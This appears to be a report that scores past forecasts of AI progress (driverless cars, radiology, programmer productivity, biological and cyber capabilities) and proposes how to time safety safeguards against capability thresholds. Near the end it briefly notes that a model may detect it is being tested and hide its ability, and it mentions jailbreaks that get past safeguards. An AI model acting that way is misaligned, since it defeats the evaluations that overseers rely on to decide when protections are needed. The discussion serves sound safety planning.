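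Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) states that no human driver controls the car, "either in the vehicle or remotely". Both accounts can be true, since remote staff can tell a car which way to go without steering or braking. But the cars do depend on those staff. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals, but at some they waited for a person to confirm it was safe to go. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions.

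Brooks later relaxed his rule for a different prediction, that it would be 2028 or later before 50 of the 100 largest US cities had driverless taxis. He now counts services with remote staff as driverless, and the prediction is safe even so. Under the same relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction would be clearly wrong.

His forecasts about robots have been more convincing. In 2018 he predicted that it would be at least 2026 before a laboratory demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its clutter and steps, and at least 2030 before anyone could buy one. By mid-2026 he knew of no such demonstration, nor of one by a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, which he had thought possible from 2025. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were much more optimistic and expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022.

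To explain the slow progress, Brooks points out that a nine-year-old can climb unfamiliar steps to a dark porch, work out how a drop box opens and put a parcel in it on the first try. Humanoid robots dance and somersault, but they do so on hard floors and after practising those exact movements. He argues that developers train robots like video game characters and neglect the forces and weights that matter when a robot helps an old person out of bed. The main improvement he sees in eight years is that suction grippers have become good at picking objects out of a jumbled pile.

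His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoid ones. But the makers of humanoid robots have also missed their own target dates. In 2022 Musk hoped to have Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, ready for production in 2023. In April 2026 Tesla was still installing the production lines.

Language models improved faster than he expected. He predicted that before 2023 no laboratory would show a conversational program that both keeps track of long-term context and avoids recognisable patterns. ChatGPT met the second condition in November 2022, as a public product rather than a laboratory demonstration. In January 2026 he still judged the first condition unmet, because models have no lasting memory of their own. By then, commercial chatbots could store notes from earlier conversations and look them up, so whether they met the condition depends on whether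 such notes count as keeping track of context.

Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. He counts language models as proof that he was right, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. His timing was good, but language models are deep learning, as his own description of their many-layered neural networks shows. His 2018 list mostly covered areas where AI advanced slowly and left out programming and mathematics, where it advanced fastest, so his scorecard doesn't represent the field as a whole.

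### Radiologists

Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of radiologists in the United States kept growing, and AI Forecast Ledger cites a 2025 article that reports a significant shortage. The writer Deena Mousa reported in 2025 that they earned an average of $520,000 a year, about 48% more than in 2015. A new doctor needs about five years to qualify in the specialty, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would have begun to run short of radiologists in about 2021, the year by which he expected software to outperform them.

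His forecast of the technology did better, at least on a narrow test. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University built a program that beat the average of four radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. Other researchers soon found that such programs can do worse on scans from hospitals they were not trained on. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, published in 2023, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. The radiologists found at least as many cancers with 44% fewer readings.

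None of this means that AI does better than radiologists on every kind of scan, which is what many people understood Hinton to be predicting. He said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Even perfect image analysis would leave much of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. If a program takes over a share s of a job and does it instantly, the same staff can handle

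1 / (1 − s)

times as much work. With s at 0.36, that is 1.56 times. If cheaper and faster readings led doctors to order 56% more scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

### An experiment with programmers

Benchmark scores rose faster in programming than in other kinds of office work, and METR tested whether the gains carried over to real projects. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

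Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. Because the tasks were fixed before the toss, AI could not make the results look better simply by producing more code, a weakness of several earlier studies. The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when they could use AI. The measure was

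S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Source | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the experts had expected about 62. They knew the study's design and which projects it included. They may have relied on earlier experiments, one of which found that AI made programmers 56% faster. But the task in that experiment was to write a simple web server, and the training data for models probably included many such programs.

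The programmers knew their own code so well that AI had little to add. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and correcting its output. They complained that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. In a separate preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. These omissions would not have affected its score on SWE-bench Verified, which is based only on automatic tests.

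A study of sixteen people in one unusual setting can't show how AI affects programmers in general. Becker and colleagues said that AI might help newcomers to a project a lot, and that better models might soon reverse the result.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now shortened the returning programmers' tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It shortened the new programmers' tasks by 4%, with a confidence interval that also included zero.

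METR considers these figures too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse, and it is now redesigning the study. If the true saving had reached 38% by early 2026, the experts predicted the right amount but expected it about a year too early.

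Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate was that AI tripled participants' speed. Looking back, participants thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

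### Why whole jobs take longer

Benchmarks mostly report average performance, but doing a job often depends on handling rare cases well. At half a million rides a week, a fault that occurs once in a million rides will appear about every two weeks. Roadworks, blackouts and police roadblocks are each uncommon, and developers can't list all such situations in advance. As failures become rarer, confirming each further reduction also takes more testing.

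Liability makes those rare failures expensive. A company that removes the driver becomes responsible for mistakes that would have been the driver's responsibility. Cruise, the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, never recovered from one accident. A hospital has a similar reason to keep a radiologist who signs each report, even where software is just as accurate.

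Regulators also consider more than average crash rates. California banned Waymo from freeways, despite its low crash rate, until the company shows that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. Reimer thinks people expect machines to be better than humans, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Forecasters who predict only when software will match a human driver therefore leave out the standard it will have to meet.

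AI companies' revenue grew faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted, which is the best evidence against a general rule that use lags behind capability. A customer can pay for AI that helps with only a tenth of a job. The worker who uses it catches many of its mistakes and remains responsible for the rest, and the seller usually needs no fleet of vehicles or permit for each city. A forecaster could therefore be too early in predicting that AI would replace an occupation and too late in predicting that people in that occupation would pay for it.

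Revenue from AI shows that a planner shouldn't add several years to every AI forecast just because driverless cars were late. Waymo needed 11 years to get from one passenger to half a million rides a week partly because it had to satisfy regulators and avoid hurting anyone, which someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to do. Revenue doesn't prove that AI is useful in every case, though, because METR's first group believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

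## Biology, cybersecurity and other dangerous capabilities

Many safety plans depend heavily on forecasts of how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. These forecasts are hard to check because no responsible researcher would run the most direct test.

### Amodei's testimony

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, warned a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July about the misuse of AI in biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether models could supply specialised knowledge that people can't get from Google or textbooks. The models could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a "substantial risk" that in two to three years models would supply everything still missing, if developers took no precautions. This could give many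 more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei called AI progress "predictable" and gave the growth rates behind his view. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates make AI about 6 to 20 times as powerful each year by his rough measure, or 32 to 8,000 times as powerful after two to three years. But they don't show how much more powerful a model would have to be to supply the missing knowledge. Amodei relied on Anthropic's tests for that, and he described them only in outline.

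His dates run from July 2025 to July 2026. He gave no probability, and "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 50%. The forecast also assumes that developers add no safeguards. Because they did add them, the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. Scoring the forecast requires looking at what models can do when testers switch the safeguards off.

Early evidence gave little support to the idea that models were already dangerous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which 45 people planned a hypothetical biological attack. Teams with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. The result fits what Amodei had said about the models of 2023, but doesn't test what he said about later ones.

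### Stronger safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its rules require the stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic had warned when it launched its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it might soon apply these safeguards.

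OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. The company treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this classification a precaution and says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help.

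The test results were mixed. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, though all the models beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT Agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

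*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold in April. It explained that several small improvements could together carry a model past the threshold. ChatGPT Agent's higher rating therefore doesn't reflect a sudden jump in capability.

In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way and would probably cross the threshold soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports a similar warning from the company about its upcoming models. These forecasts came true within months, but OpenAI was predicting a decision it would make itself.

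By July 2025, both companies had concluded that they could no longer rule out their models giving novices serious help, but neither had confirmed that its model could do so.

### Biologists expected a much longer wait

Outside experts expected progress to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

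Most participants in one survey expected AI to first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems and was developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. By April 2025, within months of the survey, o3 had matched the top team.

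The forecast was more than five years too late, so it was wrong even if matching a team doesn't count as outperforming it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. o3 also beat 94% of individual virologists on the questions that suited them. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5, which exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. The results were less conclusive on tests that required the model to carry out a task.

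The participants also estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. Since o3 had already done so, the experts' answers implied a risk five times as high as their overall estimate.

But when the institute surveyed a largely expert group later in 2025, after o3's result was public, the median was 0.3% again, even though the second survey used a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The groups were different, so the forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent. The later group may have thought that safeguards would work, or that doing well on the test mattered less than the first group had supposed.

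### The laboratory trial

The second survey also included a forecast about laboratory work, and this time the experts expected too much of AI. In summer 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It chose at random who could use language models as well as the internet, and removed the biological safeguards from some of the models. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. The table gives their median forecasts, from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

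| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded without models and about four with them. With so few successes, the true rate for novices with models could be as high as about 13%, so the trial can't rule out that models doubled the success rate. It does show that the median forecast of 27% was far too high.

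The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, the success rate with models would be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Biology experts made opposite mistakes about AI in the same year. They expected models to answer difficult laboratory questions years later than the models did, and to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did. Moving every biological forecast earlier to correct the first mistake would have made the second one worse.

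Amodei was largely right about knowledge. Models had overtaken most virologists on the test shortly before the period he named, two to three years after his forecast, while most of the experts surveyed expected this to take much longer. The evidence doesn't confirm his larger concern, that AI would enable many more people to carry out an attack. The trial found no sign of this, but it used models from the start of the period he named, and developers released much stronger ones before that period ended.

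### Cybersecurity

Amodei had also warned about cyberattacks, where programs can carry out more of the work themselves. The clearest forecast in this field is from AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024. The median participant expected the best score on Cybench to reach 62% by the end of 2025, and it reached 82%. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, which took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours each. Ajeya Cotra notes that the 82% came from Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. Counting the missing task as a failure would only lower the score to 80%.

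A few dozen participants explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found that many of those who guessed low had described the benchmark as hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic published its result.

The participants also started from a figure that was too low. The organisers told them that the best score so far was 35%, but OpenAI's o1 had scored 45% in a US government test. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) says the organisers hadn't known about that test. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points, and the same gain from 45% would have given 72%. On that reckoning, the low starting figure caused half of the 20-point error.

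Competition tasks are still easier than attacking a real network. In July 2025, none of the OpenAI models tested could break into a simulated online shop unless the testers supplied part of the code. OpenAI placed ChatGPT Agent below its High threshold for cybersecurity. Less than eight months later, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had already introduced similar safeguards for GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialised coding model.

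The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and attackers linked to governments were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, but according to the review, it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Even a perfect forecast of Cybench scores could not have resolved that uncertainty, because the same skill helps people exploit flaws and fix them.

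### Predicting a company's risk rating

The AI Digest survey also asked about danger more directly, using the ratings OpenAI gave its own models before adding safeguards. Participants estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change | Median forecast | Ruling | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
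| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average penalty for the three scored questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Almost two-thirds of the total penalty comes from the biological question. A model could reach the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters argued that models would not be able to do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the chance that OpenAI would decide a model could do the second.

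The ruling on that question is doubtful because in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework on which the survey had based its questions. The new version covers biological and chemical threats together and moves nuclear and radiological ones to a separate research list. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would rule the question ambiguous, but the final results counted it as a yes. Metaculus had still not resolved the same question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, in July 2026, when the forecast there was 10%. Counting the question as a yes makes the forecasters' average penalty worse than a coin flip's, while leaving it out gives them a good average of 0.14 on the other two questions.

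The other two questions, on autonomy and cybersecurity, would also have been impossible to score if OpenAI had changed its rating system in January. Instead, OpenAI first raised its autonomy rating to medium with o3-mini and its cybersecurity rating to medium with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Both changes came less than three months after the survey closed. OpenAI then abolished the low and medium levels and split autonomy into several categories.

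OpenAI did drop persuasion as a category this way. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now covers only risks of severe harm, meaning harm that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit and would handle it through other rules. The 40% forecast therefore can't be used to determine whether models became more persuasive in 2025.

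Even under a stable framework, the company decides the rating. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and applies what the framework calls "holistic judgment", and top management can reject the group's advice. Forecasters therefore have to predict how cautious these people will be. A high rating obliges the company to build costly safeguards before release, which gives it a reason to delay assigning one, but it may also fear being blamed if it releases a dangerous model without them. In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), an OpenAI staff member says that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

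The new framework's wording also allows different answers. Under it, a model has High biological capability if it gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. A model could meet that standard while adding little to what other AI systems already offer. The Active Site trial instead compared novices who used models with novices who had the internet of 2025, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating.

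Precaution also makes it harder to score forecasts of when a capability will arrive. A forecast that OpenAI would treat a model as High by July 2025 was correct. But OpenAI did so before it had evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Its announcement therefore can't be used to score a forecast that a model would have that capability by then. The capability could have arrived that month or years later.

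Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the tests, because OpenAI and SecureBio keep many of the questions private. Publishing them would let the answers leak into training data, and some of the material could help an attacker. Even the published scores can't always be compared over time. By the time it tested ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had replaced its hacking challenges with a harder set on which models score roughly 30 to 50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set, but the scores it had published earlier can't be combined with the new ones into a single trend.

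## Setting a planning horizon for safety work

A company that wants a safeguard ready before a dangerous capability arrives has to decide when to start building it. The planning horizon is how far ahead that decision relies on a forecast. A planner can set it in seven steps:

1. Name the capability and the safeguard it calls for.
2. Estimate how long the safeguard will take to build, test and approve.
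3. Choose an indicator, and decide which level of it counts as the threshold.
4. Take the range of likely errors from the record of that kind of forecast.
5. Count back from the early end of the range to find the start date.
6. Decide how often to measure the indicator again.
7. Decide what to do if a model passes the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

### Capability, safeguard and lead time

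The first step needs a more specific capability than "dangerous biology". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It passes the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new kind of weapon. At the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of the model. At the higher one, it recommends security that makes theft unlikely even by well-funded attackers. That security takes much longer to build, so a planner who treated the two thresholds as one would start work on at least one safeguard at the wrong time.

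Companies rarely publish how long safeguards take, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It allowed about ten and a half months and finished in seven and a half. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in success, because research progress is hard to predict. It already had a method in mind and judged the result itself, so this project is weak evidence about how long other safeguards will take.

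In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman also suggested preparing defences outside the company, such as better security for power and water systems. AI companies don't control how long that work takes. Estimates of lead times are uncertain too, so a cautious planner uses the long end of the range.

### Choosing an indicator

A good indicator changes well before the dangerous capability arrives, and testers can still measure it when the threshold is near. Time horizons are becoming hard to measure, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

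METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, suggests publishing two test scores for each dangerous capability. The first is the score below which the company is confident that a model lacks the capability. The second is the company's best guess of what a model with the capability would score. If the two scores are far apart, the test is a poor guide to when the danger begins.

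The template recommends tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could also do. A model that fails such a task, even after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, very probably lacks the capability, so failure is good evidence that there is still time. Success is poor evidence that time has run out, because a model without the capability may also succeed.

### How early is early

The early end of the range should be based on forecasts of the same kind. The table shows how much of the predicted wait had passed when AI reached the forecast level or, for MATH, nearly reached it.

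| Forecast | Share of the predicted wait |
|---|---|
| Time horizons doubling every 7 months, when the true figure is 3.6 | About half |
| Altman's five years for legal and medical work | About 40% |
| Hypermind forecasters' four years for scores on MATH | About a quarter |
| Expert panel's median of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | Less than a quarter |
| Biologists' wait of more than five years on the virology test | Less than a tenth |

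These are some of the worst cases of capabilities arriving earlier than forecast, whereas forecasts about driverless cars and household robots expected progress too soon. The early arrivals are still the relevant cases for a planner who wants to know how soon a capability could arrive. If a capability depends mainly on language, code or mathematics, a panel's median date is not a safe basis for delaying safety work.

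Forecasts of a benchmark score need a margin in points. The six methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested had typical errors of 8 to 20 points for leading models. If the danger threshold is 60% and the forecast for next year is 50%, the planner should allow for a model passing the threshold that year.

How far towards the early end to plan depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let e be the cost of a month in which the capability exists without the safeguard, and i the cost of a month in which the finished safeguard sits unused. Finishing one month later costs e if the capability has already arrived and saves i if it hasn't. The cheapest finishing date is therefore the one at which

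probability that the capability has already arrived = i / (i + e)

If exposure is nine times as bad as idleness, the planner should finish by the date when the capability has a 10% chance of having arrived. The median date is right only if the two are equally bad.

### A worked example

Suppose the indicator has to double four times to reach the threshold, a 16-fold increase, and the safeguard takes nine months. The table compares METR's first and latest estimates of how fast time horizons double.

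| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | Month 28 | Month 14.4 |
| Latest safe start | Month 19 | Month 5.4 |
| Result of starting in month 19 | Ready on time | 13.6 months late |
| Result of starting in month 5 | 14 months early | Ready just in time |

A planner who trusts the slower rate can wait until month 19 to start work, but if the faster rate is correct, the capability arrives more than four months before then. If exposure is nine times as bad as idleness, starting in month 5 is better on average when the faster rate has more than about a 10% chance of being right.

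Starting in month 5 leaves almost no room for other errors. If the safeguard takes twelve months instead of nine, work has to start in month 2. The starting level may also be wrong. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was almost two and a half doublings above its central estimate. If the indicator's true value in the example were that far above its measured value, the capability would arrive in about five and a half months at the faster rate, and even a team that started a nine-month safeguard today would finish more than three months late.

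If the company tests every six months, the indicator grows 1.8-fold between tests at the slower rate and 3.2-fold at the faster one. To limit growth between tests to 1.8-fold at the faster rate, the company would have to test every three months.

### Testing intervals in developers' rules

Several companies have used effective compute to decide when to test again. This measure counts better algorithms as extra compute, so a method that halves the operations needed for a given result doubles the effective compute. The table shows how the rules have changed.

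| Rules | When to test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | After a twofold increase in effective compute |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Before major releases, with no fixed number |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After a sixfold increase, or three months of further training |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Regularly", with no fixed number |
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold increase, or three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of improvements |
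| METR's template | After a fourfold increase, and at least every six months |

At the growth rates that Shah and colleagues cite, effective compute rises about elevenfold a year. A fourfold increase then takes about seven months and a sixfold increase about nine, so the time limits, which are set in months, would usually have been reached first. These time limits also guard against improvements that a company can miss when it estimates compute, such as the training methods behind reasoning models.

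Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the procedure above. It sets an "alert threshold" for each danger, low enough to warn that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company said a later version might reach the dangerous level within months, and that it had sped up work on safeguards. This approach requires a forecast only as far as the next round of tests, which is much easier than predicting the year a model will reach the dangerous level.

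Anthropic has changed its safety commitments as well as its testing schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations in some circumstances where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Outside planners can therefore no longer count on Anthropic to pause on its own if its safeguards aren't ready in time.

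In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes more about its plans and risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to a public list of safety goals, though these are not "hard commitments". Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by April. One was to launch its most ambitious security research projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

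Under its current policy, Anthropic will consider AI research automated if models could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

In October 2026, METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. This is close to the threshold, but the policy sets a demanding baseline, which is the fastest progress Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Most of METR's key evidence remains secret, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, and it gives them little warning.

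OpenAI rewrote its rules in 2026 and described them that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. These checks are triggered by a model's stage of development or release, rather than by elapsed time or compute. An early review can catch a danger before customers have the model, but if the safeguard takes nine months to prepare, it won't be ready in time unless the company holds the model back for that long.

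### The European duty to forecast

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

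Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to predict when new ones will arise. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, large developers must publish how they set and assess danger thresholds, though they don't have to estimate when a model will pass one.

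The code allows for the kind of error range that a planner needs, and a company that writes down its assumptions will learn more easily from a wrong estimate. But the estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. They also cover only the company's own models, while a planner usually wants to know when any developer's model will have the capability.

### Have the companies made forecasts that anyone can score?

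OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-4 in advance but published them only with the results. There seems to be no public register of predictions for later models.

Later forecasts from companies have had dates or clear tests, but seldom both. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and described a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The date is clear enough to score, but the description is not, because a model can prove famous theorems and still write poor prose. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and he said the company might fail to meet it. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki warned AI-driven research could bring breakthroughs in training "as early as 2027".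 That wording gives only the earliest date, so a lack of breakthroughs in 2027 would not prove him wrong.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who had forecast when a model would pass either threshold would have to establish which definition applied.

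Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks is the best example of a forecast that outsiders can score. It had a start date, a deadline, a test and a rough level of confidence. Although it was about a safeguard, a company could write a capability forecast in the same way: "We give a 30% chance that, by 1 July 2027, one of our models will score above 80% on this test without safeguards." If publishing the forecast would help competitors, an outside organisation could keep it secret and release it after the deadline.

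### Planning by dates or by triggers

Planners can start safety work on a fixed date, or they can choose a trigger and start when a test result crosses a threshold.

Planning around a forecast date allows safety work to begin before there is any sign of danger. For example, a government can start training inspectors in 2024 instead of waiting for a test result in 2026. A date also lets an organisation hire people, set a budget and order equipment. But forecast dates have a poor record, particularly where AI has advanced fastest. If a capability arrives later than forecast, managers may cancel the safeguard planned for it and be reluctant to fund the next one.

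Triggers require less agreement about the future. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, says some companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Open Philanthropy notes that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can accept commitments to act on these triggers, because nothing happens until a model meets the condition. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments on frontier safety.

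The weakness of triggers is that they depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy argues that tests of AI capabilities are "not on track" for the role people expect them to play. Testers may fail to bring out all of a model's ability, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case a company that tested a smaller model would get no warning.

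Triggers also don't remove the need to forecast. A trigger has to fire early enough for the company to build the safeguard, and a model may cross it the day after a test. If L is the lead time, T the time between tests and d the doubling time, the trigger has to sit below the danger threshold by a factor of

2^((L + T)/d)

With a nine-month safeguard and tests every six months, the factor is 4.4 if the indicator doubles every seven months and 18 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The threshold in the worked example is only 16 times the current level, so at the faster rate a properly placed trigger would already have fired. Testing every three months would reduce the factor from 18 to 10 and let the company wait a little longer. Choosing the factor requires the same guess about the rate of progress as choosing a date.

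For this reason, companies need to set dates for safeguards that take a long time to build, but can rely on triggers for those they can build quickly. If a filter for dangerous requests takes three weeks to adapt, a company can wait for a test result before starting. Security against a hostile government may take years, so a trigger would have to be set at a capability level so far below the dangerous one that reaching it would reveal very little. Many projects can combine the two approaches. For example, a company could design the safeguard and train staff by a fixed date, then leave the most expensive part until a test gives warning. Bowman recommends something similar for the tests themselves, which he thinks developers should begin trying out one level of danger ahead.

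The trigger should also cover other developers' models, including those that anyone can download. A ministry that waits for one company's test results will not learn from them that a competitor's model has reached the threshold first.

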